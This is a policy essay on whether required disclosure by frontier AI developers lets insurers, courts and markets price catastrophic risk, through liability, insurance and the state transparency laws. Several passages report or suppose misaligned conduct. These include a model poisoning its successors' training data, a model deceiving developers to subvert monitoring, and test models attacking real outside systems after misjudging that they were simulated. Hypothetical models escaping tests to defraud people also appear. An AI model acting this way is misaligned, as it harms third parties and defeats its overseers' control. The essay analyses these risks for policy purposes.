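# Disclosure and the pricing of AI risk by insurers, courts, investors and customers

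## The claim that disclosure lets markets price AI risk

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers usually know more about their models' dangers than outsiders do. Some lawyers, economists and policy writers argue that if developers had to publish what they know, insurers, courts, investors and customers could put a price on the risk, and developers would take more care so that they paid less. The idea appeals to people who distrust detailed safety rules because it lets companies choose their own precautions. The state's main role would be to ensure that developers disclose what they know and that whoever causes harm pays for it.

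In this argument, disclosure means information about models, safeguards or incidents that a developer gives to the public or to a named party, such as a regulator or an insurer. Catastrophic risk means a small chance of very large harm, ranging from a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars to a biological attack that kills thousands to human extinction. A pricing method that works for the cyberattack may be useless for extinction.

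### Why the risk has no price to begin with

Much of the risk from frontier AI is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. For example, a café that plays music until two in the morning sells more drinks, but its prices don't include the sleep lost by the people upstairs. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) gives the case of a rogue model that attacks some company's computers without directly harming its own developer or user. Neither the developer nor the user has much reason to pay to prevent such an attack.

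The usual legal remedy is tort liability, the duty to pay for wrongfully harming others, which victims enforce by suing. A driver who hits a parked car while reading a text message must pay the owner for the repair, and knowing this gives drivers a reason to watch the road. Under a negligence rule, the driver pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay regardless. Tort law already applies to AI developers for at least some harms. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "America's current default governance mechanism" for frontier development, though he thinks it a poor one.

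Insurance turns a large, uncertain bill into a small, certain one. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and rebuilding costs $300,000, the expected loss is $300 per house, and an insurer that collects somewhat more than that from every owner can pay for the fires. The premium can also reward care. Trout, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, points to Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance favoured safer building. (Trout writes for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that develops standards and risk models for insurers and so has a stake in the analogy.)

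But insurance can also make people careless. Someone with full theft cover may stop locking their bicycle. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging less to customers who use a good lock, provided it can tell who does. The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that a legal requirement to carry liability insurance tends to improve the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful people are, and weakens it when they cannot.

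Liability also deters people less when they cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of damage. A court can order them to pay the full sum but can collect only $30,000, so the remaining $70,000 has no deterrent effect. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The judgment proof problem* that going without insurance can then be rational, because seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would pay for liability that the buyer would never have borne. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Weil notes that the biggest harms AI might cause greatly exceed what its developers would fetch in liquidation.

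Some invented numbers show how these pieces fit together. Suppose a developer's model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to strangers. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year would halve the chance, and so save $5 million in expected harm. Society should want the developer to buy it. Whether the developer wants to depends on who pays:

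| The developer's position | Expected yearly charge without the safeguard | With it | Saving | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owes no damages | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Owes full damages and can pay them | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Owes full damages, has no insurance and only $2 billion in assets | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Has full insurance from an insurer that cannot see the safeguard | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | No |

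When the insurer cannot see the safeguard, disclosing it can lower the premium by $5 million. But publishing the same facts changes nothing by itself for a developer that owes no damages or could never pay them. This is the main reason debates about disclosure keep turning into debates about liability.

### The five steps

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. The developer knows something about the risk that its models pose.
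2. It must publish what it knows.
3. Others use the information to estimate the expected loss: the probability of each kind of harm times its cost, added up.
4. They charge the developer for that loss, through insurance premiums, court damages, a lower share price or stricter contract terms.
5. The developer takes more care, because care lowers the charge.

Each of these steps can fail, and the following sections test them against the law and what insurers, investors and customers have done.

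Developers may know little about the risks they are asked to disclose. Ball stresses that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. A company that must publish whatever it finds also has some reason to look less hard, and what it does publish may be too vague to use. Losses are even harder to estimate when few have happened. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers who seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from their policies because they find the risks "too broad, diverse, and obscure to price correctly". Where insurers exclude AI, they offer developers no discount to work towards.

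The charge has to depend on the developer's conduct. A premium based only on a company's revenue raises money but gives the company no reason to be more careful. Even a developer that faces a charge based on conduct may find it cheaper to look careful than to be careful, for instance by paying lawyers to keep damaging facts out of the record.

The second step, the duty to publish, is less obviously necessary than the others, because an insurer can refuse to write a policy until it has seen the test results, or charge more for what it cannot see. For this reason, Weil would have the law require developers to carry liability insurance, and expects them to volunteer information because the quickest way to a lower premium would be to "make the risk legible through transparency". Such bargaining works for parties that can withhold something the developer wants, such as coverage. But most members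 of the public, including strangers whom a model might harm next year, have no contract with the developer and nothing to bargain with. The case for a legal duty of public disclosure is strongest on their behalf and weaker on behalf of insurers, who can ask for the information themselves.

### Prices as carriers of knowledge

The chain draws on an older idea about what prices do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single person or central board has all the facts an economy depends on, because they are scattered among people who each know only their own part of it. In his example, a new use for tin is found or a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and thousands of users who don't know which happened start to use less tin and look for substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hayek called the price system a "mechanism for communicating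 information". Its great merit, he argued, is that each participant needs to know very little.

Applied to AI, the argument is that insurance premiums could reflect danger in the way the price of tin reflects scarcity. If one way of training or releasing a model cost far more to insure than another, a chief executive would have reason to avoid it without having to follow every argument about biological weapons or model escape.

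The analogy between tin and AI risk is incomplete. Tin has a price because people who want it bid for it. Nobody bids for the absence of an AI catastrophe, since the possible victims are millions of strangers who cannot organise to pay for their own safety and arguably should not have to. Nobody has a reason to trade in the risk until liability makes the developer owe compensation for the harm. Hayek's essay is also weak support for written disclosure. The knowledge it treats as most important is local and fleeting, the sort that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and so cannot reach a central authority in statistical form. If an engineer's sense that a model is behaving oddly is knowledge of that sort, a published safety report will lose much of it. The essay better supports letting the developer's own staff choose precautions than relying on outsiders to price the risk from documents.

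The argument as a whole should not be attributed to libertarians. A LessWrong forum post, *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, uses the label but covers only the fourth step, charging developers for the risk they impose. Trout writes that "leveraging market solutions is essential", but does so on behalf of a company that sells one. Ball is affiliated with the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, and cites Hayek, but wants less tort liability for developers, whereas the pricing argument requires that liability to impose substantial costs on them.

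Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), who blame market competition for much of the danger from AI, give the plainest statement of the disclosure half of this claim. In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, they say that disclosures to investors "convert a company’s private knowledge into publicly verifiable facts", which auditors, banks, journalists and courts can then act on. They want American securities regulators to define which AI incidents a company must report. They also say that the story of a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings, so their case covers commercial risks but not the extreme end of catastrophic risk.

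### Complement or substitute

Two safety measures are complements if each makes the other more effective. A dashboard camera makes it easier to win a lawsuit after a crash, and the possibility of a lawsuit makes the camera worth buying. Two measures are substitutes if having one is a reason to drop the other, as a household with a good alarm may decide it doesn't need a guard dog. Almost everyone in this debate favours some disclosure, but they disagree about whether it complements other safety measures or substitutes for them.

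Tomei, Jain and Franklin, writing in January 2025, give disclosure the broadest role. In their framework, insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence all depend on standardised disclosure, because insurers, auditors, buyers and investors need to compare developers and cannot do so if each company reports in its own way. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public, and they treat disclosure as a complement to regulation, among other things.

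Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on a California working group's draft report on frontier models, argue that transparency makes lawsuits and contracts work better but cannot replace them. They note that a company that expects never to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, prioritize reporting over liability, arguing that greater liability would do little for safety because insurers lack the data to price most AI risks. They approve of California's decision in 2025 to pass a transparency law, a year after the governor vetoed a bill that relied on liability. Disclosure substitutes for liability in that law, but they also expect the reported data to help insurers measure risk later, which would make the two complements. A reply from the Institute for Law & AI in January 2026 disputed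 their pessimism about insurers.

Ball's private governance proposal is the clearest substitute for liability on offer, although it relies on certification, which is narrower than disclosure to the public. A legislature would set up a commission to license private standard-setting bodies. A developer could choose to join one, meet its published standards and undergo an annual audit. In return it would gain a safe harbour (immunity) from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The immunity would lapse if the developer acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would never cover the developer's own use of a model, so a company whose system escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people could still be sued. If the commission found that a private body had ignored violations, it could revoke the body's licence, and every company under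 that body would immediately lose its protection. This threat is meant to keep developers from crowding into the most lenient body. Ball also allows for a weaker version in which full immunity stops at some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, either courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise, or the protection would end.

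Ball's reasons amount to an argument that court damages are a poor way to price harm. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the money from tort cases reaches the victims. Plaintiffs pursue the defendant with the most money, who may not be the one most at fault. And because intelligence is useful for nearly everything, a developer liable for every misuse would be liable for a large part of human wrongdoing, whereas the law does not hold telephone companies liable when a fraudster makes a call.

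These are serious objections to pricing misuse through lawsuits, though the telephone comparison seems weaker for a model that can supply the skill a criminal lacks. Certification, the proposed remedy, also has problems. Under current proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 crash, competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated. A certificate is also a crude signal, because a developer either passes or fails. Once it has passed, adding another safeguard brings no further benefit, whereas a well-designed insurance premium would keep falling as safeguards improved.

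Legislators have so far been wary of shielding AI developers from tort liability in return for certification. California's SB 813, which would have done so, failed in 2026. The same year, Connecticut enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five certifying bodies. A certificate there will help a company in court, but people the company has harmed will still be able to sue.

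## What developers must publish and what a price requires

To price a risk, an insurer needs to know how often losses occur, how large they are, how many people or companies are exposed, how strongly losses are correlated, and how much each safeguard reduces them. Published information helps the insurer only as far as it covers these points.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that let an AI agent pay their bills. Each year one company in 200 loses money because its agent pays something it shouldn't, and the average loss is $50,000. The insurer should expect about 50 claims and $2.5 million in payouts a year, or $250 per company. If requiring a person to approve large payments would prevent four-fifths of these losses, a company that adopts the rule should save about $200 on its premium.

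This assumes that the companies' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that they all use the same model, and that each year there is a 1-in-200 chance that a faulty update makes every agent malfunction. The average payout is still $2.5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $500 million at once. Such correlated losses already happen with other shared technology. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) cites industry estimates that a single outage at a technology provider in November 2025 cost between $5 billion and $15 billion.

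### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a liability bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, into a broader effort to increase transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Wiener also contrasted the two bills, calling SB 1047 "more of a liability-focused bill" in an interview that Schwarcz and Wolff quote.

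California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish information but leaves liability for harm to existing law. Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law because the act preserves all existing legal remedies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the AGORA archive).

### What the three state laws require

New York and Illinois have since copied most of California's wording, New York in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

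A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

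Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Some information goes only to officials. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These models may be more capable than any on sale.

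Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The laws recognise four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
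- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A model that destroyed $900 million of a bank's data without injuring anyone would apparently not be on the list of reportable incidents, unless it had also deceived its developer. When an incident qualifies, the report has to contain little more than the date, the reason it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the laws requires the developer to state what the incident cost, how many people were using the model or which safeguard failed.

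The laws differ mainly in timing, penalties and auditing:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
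| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| First official summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent yearly audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The caps apply to penalties for failures such as not publishing, not reporting, making misleading statements or breaking one's own framework. California's statute does not limit what victims can recover in court. Schwarcz and Wolff describe its $1 million cap as a limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people, which could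 give the impression that a catastrophe would cost the developer no more than that. A $1 million penalty is a small deterrent to bad reporting, since it is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

No other state had required an audit like the one in Illinois, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An insurer could learn from that copy that a promised safeguard exists and that someone is responsible for it, which is better evidence than a promise, but the law does not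 require the auditor to estimate how much the safeguard reduces expected losses. CSIS wants governments to go further, with licensed independent verifiers and auditable standards for assessing risk, so that underwriters (the people who decide an insurer's terms and prices) have more than guesswork to rely on.

### Who can see the reports

All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, so an insurer, investor or injured person cannot obtain them that way. Officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but outsiders have to rely on a yearly official account that anonymises and aggregates the information about incidents. Since only a handful of companies are large enough to face the full duties, an insurer might learn from this account that three serious incidents occurred, but not which developer should pay more.

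Insurers, plaintiffs and investors have other ways to get information from a developer. The exemptions apply to records the government holds, and the laws don't stop a developer from giving its insurer a copy. A plaintiff can seek documents from the developer once a lawsuit has begun, and investors can read whatever securities law requires a company to file.

Insurers can't fully rely on getting internal data from their customers. Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers and used to help run a cyber insurance firm, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that customers hesitate to share this data because the insurer might use it against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers also have a reason not to look for weaknesses in a customer's systems, because if they find one and do nothing about it, they may face a claim themselves.

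The table below compares what a price requires with what these laws put in public view.

| What a price needs | What the laws make public | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often losses occur | A yearly anonymised summary of the gravest incidents | Smaller losses, near misses and the developer's name |
| How large they are | No cost figures | The cost of each incident and who bore it |
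| How many are exposed | Release dates, languages and intended uses | Numbers of users and how much authority they give the model |
| How losses move together | Nothing directly | Which companies depend on the same model |
| What each safeguard achieves | Descriptions of safeguards, summaries of assessments and, in Illinois, audits | The reduction in losses during real use |

The laws provide the most information for the last row because lawmakers wanted to know whether developers manage risk responsibly. That is a reasonable aim for a safety law, but the resulting disclosures mostly describe procedures, and insurers also need counts and costs.

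### What an underwriter could take from a risk report

Some developers publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, assesses all of the company's models, including those used only internally. Much of it could be useful to an underwriter. It describes how harm might occur, including eight pathways for sabotage, one of which is a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also records that Anthropic's staff relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, to write code, which bears on exposure. And it distinguishes models with basic protections from those with stronger ones, such as automatic filters that screen conversations for help with weapons, much as a fire insurer's records might show which buildings have sprinklers.

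The report gives Anthropic's overall risk ratings in words: "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and for known types of chemical and biological weapon, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. "Very low" could mean one chance in a thousand each year or one in a million. For a possible $10 billion loss, the average annual cost would be $10 million in the first case and $10,000 in the second, so the premiums would differ a thousandfold.

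The ratings also concern larger losses than an insurer would usually cover. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, far above the $1 billion threshold in the state laws. Even if the chance of such a disaster is very low, the chance of a $2 billion cyberattack could be much higher, and an insurer would have more reason to worry about the cyberattack.

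METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's case and accepted the rating in only one. It agreed that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is a short record for judging a rare disaster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. METR had seen some non-public material that most insurers would not have.

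In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In a later system card, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. An underwriter could infer that the premium should probably rise, but not by how much.

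A less prominent disclosure in the August report would be more useful because it identifies a specific safeguard, how long it was off and how many exchanges were affected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. To estimate the added risk, an underwriter would also want to know how many of those exchanges involved dangerous requests and what share the filters would have blocked.

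### Why a test score is not a probability of loss

Capability tests produce numbers, but those numbers don't directly measure risk. The same Anthropic system card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests it covers. An underwriter has to estimate several other things to get from such a result to an expected loss.

Suppose that 200 groups a year would try to use a model for a serious cyberattack, and that 5% of them, or ten groups, would get past its safeguards. If 2% of those ten would succeed only because of the model, there would be one extra successful attack every five years on average. If each extra attack does $50 million of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If a court would make the developer pay in half of such cases, the expected liability is $5 million a year.

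The test score bears mainly on the 2%, and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other. A model that solves 80% of the exercises where its predecessor solved 60% might make real attacks a third more likely to succeed, or ten times more likely. It might make no difference if the exercises leave out the step that holds attackers back, such as getting the stolen money out of a bank. Proeve calls for a "validated chain" that runs from an observable signal, such as a test result, to the frequency of losses, then to their expected size and to the total across all of an insurer's policies, but had seen no public demonstration of one.

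Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers), made a similar complaint in June 2026. Its report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way: Why Restricted AI Models Are a Challenge for Insurers* (full title from Mixides (2026), *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*), responded to Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos model only to vetted partners because of its reported ability to find and exploit software flaws. On the firm's page for the report, its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, asks what follows when developers keep the most capable models "out of the hands of those we rely on to evaluate them". Pocock told Rosanes, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced."

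The report also criticized benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Gallagher Re calls them "not designed to predict real-world loss", according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Top scores on several popular tests were so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguished one model from another. The tests also do not measure whether many customers' systems would fail at the same time. An earlier Gallagher Re paper warned of this possibility, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

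The complaint about benchmarks seems the stronger of the two, since it applies to every model. Restricted release does not rule out independent testing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it strong at offensive cyber tasks, and found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well. Restriction also reduces exposure, because fewer people can misuse the model. An insurer that covers the developer can insist on access. But Pocock's warning holds for the insurer of a shipping company that criminals might attack with the model, because that insurer cannot insist on access.

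Gallagher Re expects insurers who cannot evaluate models to charge more, cover less, or do both. Pocock also fears that they will use "scale and brand as proxies for safety", so a careful small developer could pay more than a careless famous one. Vague information can still change prices across the market. After the Mythos release, an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, suggested that actuaries might revisit their assumptions about how often cyber losses occur, particularly where many companies depend on one cloud provider. That could raise the price of cyber insurance for everyone without giving any particular AI developer a reason to be more careful.

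### Starting the record before the losses

Schwarcz and Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will get the data they need if the law requires reporting early enough. Companies kept most cyber incidents quiet because no law made them report anything except breaches of personal data. Schwarcz and Wolff think wider federal reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not expected insurers to gather the data themselves. Insurers cannot count past incidents that nobody recorded, so a loss record is useful only if reporting begins before the losses do.

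SB 53 fits this advice in its timing but not in its scope. Three of its four kinds of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, so the record of actual harm will omit the less serious harms that could help predict disasters. Fire insurers learn what causes fires from thousands of small kitchen fires.

Events in 2026 show how much the definitions can miss. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models attacked real systems outside the company. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

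If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, this case seems to fit none of the four definitions, because the model misjudged where it was rather than setting out to deceive its developer. Yet an insurer could learn from near misses like this one how often such tests go wrong. The delay also matters, because California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that does not check its transcripts has nothing to report.

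New York could fix some of this without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information gathered after a critical safety incident. The office could ask what each incident cost, how many users it affected and which safeguard failed. It could also try to extend reporting to near misses, where losses are small but frequent, so the record would grow fastest.

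## How published information enters a negligence case

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into a hospital group's computers. Surgeons have to postpone operations, a patient dies, and the group spends $80 million restoring its systems. To win damages from the developer for negligence, the victims must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused their harm, and that the law recognises that harm as damage. The information the developer published before the attack helps a great deal in proving duty and breach, but much less in proving causation and damage.

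### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Whether a developer owes a duty of care depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the harm, and a published risk assessment can come close to settling that. If a developer reports that its model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and someone later uses the model to break into a system, the developer can hardly argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

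A harder problem is that a criminal came between the developer and the victims, and American courts often hesitate to make one party pay for another's crime. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should be liable for misuse, just as nuclear operators are liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operators failed to secure their plants. When a model attacks on its own, there may be no criminal to blame. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026), and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

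Breach means the developer did less than a reasonably careful company would have. A company's own safety framework does not set the legal standard, but a jury can usually hear that the company broke it. If the framework said that filters screened every conversation for help with cyberattacks, and engineers had switched the filters off to save money, the plaintiff's lawyer can present a simple case for breach. Rivals' frameworks also help the plaintiff, because they show that a precaution is practical. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal weight, since American courts often look to customs and standards when judging whether a defendant took reasonable care. A careful developer can use the same documents in its defence.

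To prove causation, the victims must show that the harm more likely than not would have been avoided if the developer had taken the missing precaution. Suppose a filter would have stopped 40 of every 100 attacks like this one. In each case the filter probably would not have stopped the attack, so every victim loses and the developer pays nothing for leaving it out. Charges based on these verdicts are too low. If the filter would have stopped 60, every victim can win, including the 40 it would not have saved, and charges based on the verdicts are too high.

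A court needs good incident records to tell these cases apart. The yearly summaries that three states plan to publish will not include the share of attacks that a safeguard stopped. The developer's own logs may contain the model's responses to the attackers, but the victims will probably have to sue to see those logs.

American negligence law compensates injuries and property damage much more readily than lost income alone. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near Los Angeles could not recover purely economic losses from a gas leak that had driven thousands of their customers out of the area. By the same reasoning, shops that lost a week's sales because an AI-assisted attack shut down a payment network might recover nothing, however careless the developer had been. Near misses bring no damages, so although Anthropic's 133 million contractor exchanges without bioweapon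 filters would be striking evidence, nobody can sue for negligence over them unless one led to harm.

### What plaintiffs can already get through discovery

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. In federal court, discovery covers any material that is relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged (privilege mainly protects confidential dealings with lawyers). A plaintiff can ask for internal emails, unredacted test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved a launch, and can question engineers under oath. A published summary contains much less, which could suggest that negligence law has little need of mandatory disclosure.

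But plaintiffs have to reach discovery first. A federal judge can dismiss a complaint at the outset unless the facts it alleges make the claim plausible, and a stranger harmed by a model may know nothing about how the developer tested it. A published framework or risk report can supply those facts. A disclosure law that requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and keep the unredacted documents for five years also ensures that there are records to discover.

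People outside the case also learn little from discovery. Judges often let companies keep the material confidential, and most lawsuits settle, frequently on secret terms. An insurer setting next year's premium for a different developer may learn only that a lawsuit took place.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of how careful a developer must be comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. In its modern form, the Hand formula treats leaving out a precaution as negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

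Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion loss from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. That reduction of 1 in 1,000 prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so leaving the safeguard out is negligent. Now suppose the developer's engineers know this, but the public record supports a reduction of only 1 in 10,000, which would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. Unless the plaintiff obtains the engineers' figure in discovery, the claim fails.

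The break-even point is a reduction of 1 in 2,500 in the probability of disaster, and nobody can yet measure an AI safeguard's effect on a rare disaster that precisely. A developer that calls its total risk "very low" has not said whether that risk is above 1 in 2,500. If it is below, even a safeguard that eliminated the risk would fail the test at this price. A vague record favours the developer because plaintiffs carry the burden of proof.

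Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually instruct them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the lawyers on both sides still have to argue about the same quantities, and their estimates may differ widely.

### Strict liability and industry custom

Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, whereas in a negligence case it must learn much of what the developer knows about its precautions. A developer that privately knows the safeguard's true effect expects to save $50 million in damages by spending $20 million, so under strict liability it buys the safeguard even if no outsider could prove the figure. This assumes that the developer could pay a $50 billion judgment.

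Insurers may find strict liability easier to price as well, since they don't have to guess how a jury will judge a customer's care. Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that no-fault liability, or rules that channel liability to a single party, fit best with using insurance to make companies safer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability for AI is gaining support, but that it might fail to work, discourage open-source models, or push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to run the service itself.

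When nobody can calculate whether a precaution's cost is justified by the harm it would prevent, courts in a negligence case can compare the defendant with its competitors. This comparison exposes a company that skips precautions its competitors take, but it doesn't require a company that already matches them to do more. A leading company may even hesitate to announce a costly new precaution, because plaintiffs could cite the announcement if the company later dropped the precaution. Publishing frameworks makes companies easier to compare, so it should improve the weakest companies' precautions, but it may do little to improve the best.

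Courts can find a defendant negligent even when it followed industry custom. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive the weather forecast, even though most tugs had none. Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". It was easy to weigh the precaution against the loss in that case, because a radio was cheap and the cargo was valuable. A plaintiff who says that every frontier developer is too careless has to show what the missing precaution costs and how much harm it prevents, and published reports leave out those figures.

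Leading companies might still raise their rivals' standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good practices to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. When he published that essay on November 30, Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a rival rushed out a model that later did harm, a plaintiff could cite that delay to show that waiting is practical. The rival would answer that one company's choice is not an industry custom, and that Anthropic itself said no specific incident or concern had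 prompted the delay.

### Why Weil and Arnold want liability behind insurance

Damages also matter to the other parties that might price AI risk. Weil and Arnold argue that an insurance premium tracks danger only if the insured company would otherwise have to pay for the harm. A state law requiring every developer to buy insurance would not change this. If immunity or weak enforcement meant that victims rarely collected damages, insurers would rarely pay claims, and a dangerous developer's premium could be as low as a safe one's.

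They also argue that transparency helps companies divide liability by contract. Suppose an accounting firm buys a model that misreads handwritten invoices, and the errors would cost the firm's clients $1 million a year. The firm can catch the errors by paying a clerk $100,000, while the developer would have to spend $600,000 to retrain the model. If the developer discloses the flaw, the firm can hire the clerk and accept liability for any errors in return for a $200,000 discount, and both are better off. If the developer hides the flaw, the firm may sign without knowing about it, or demand protection against every possible flaw.

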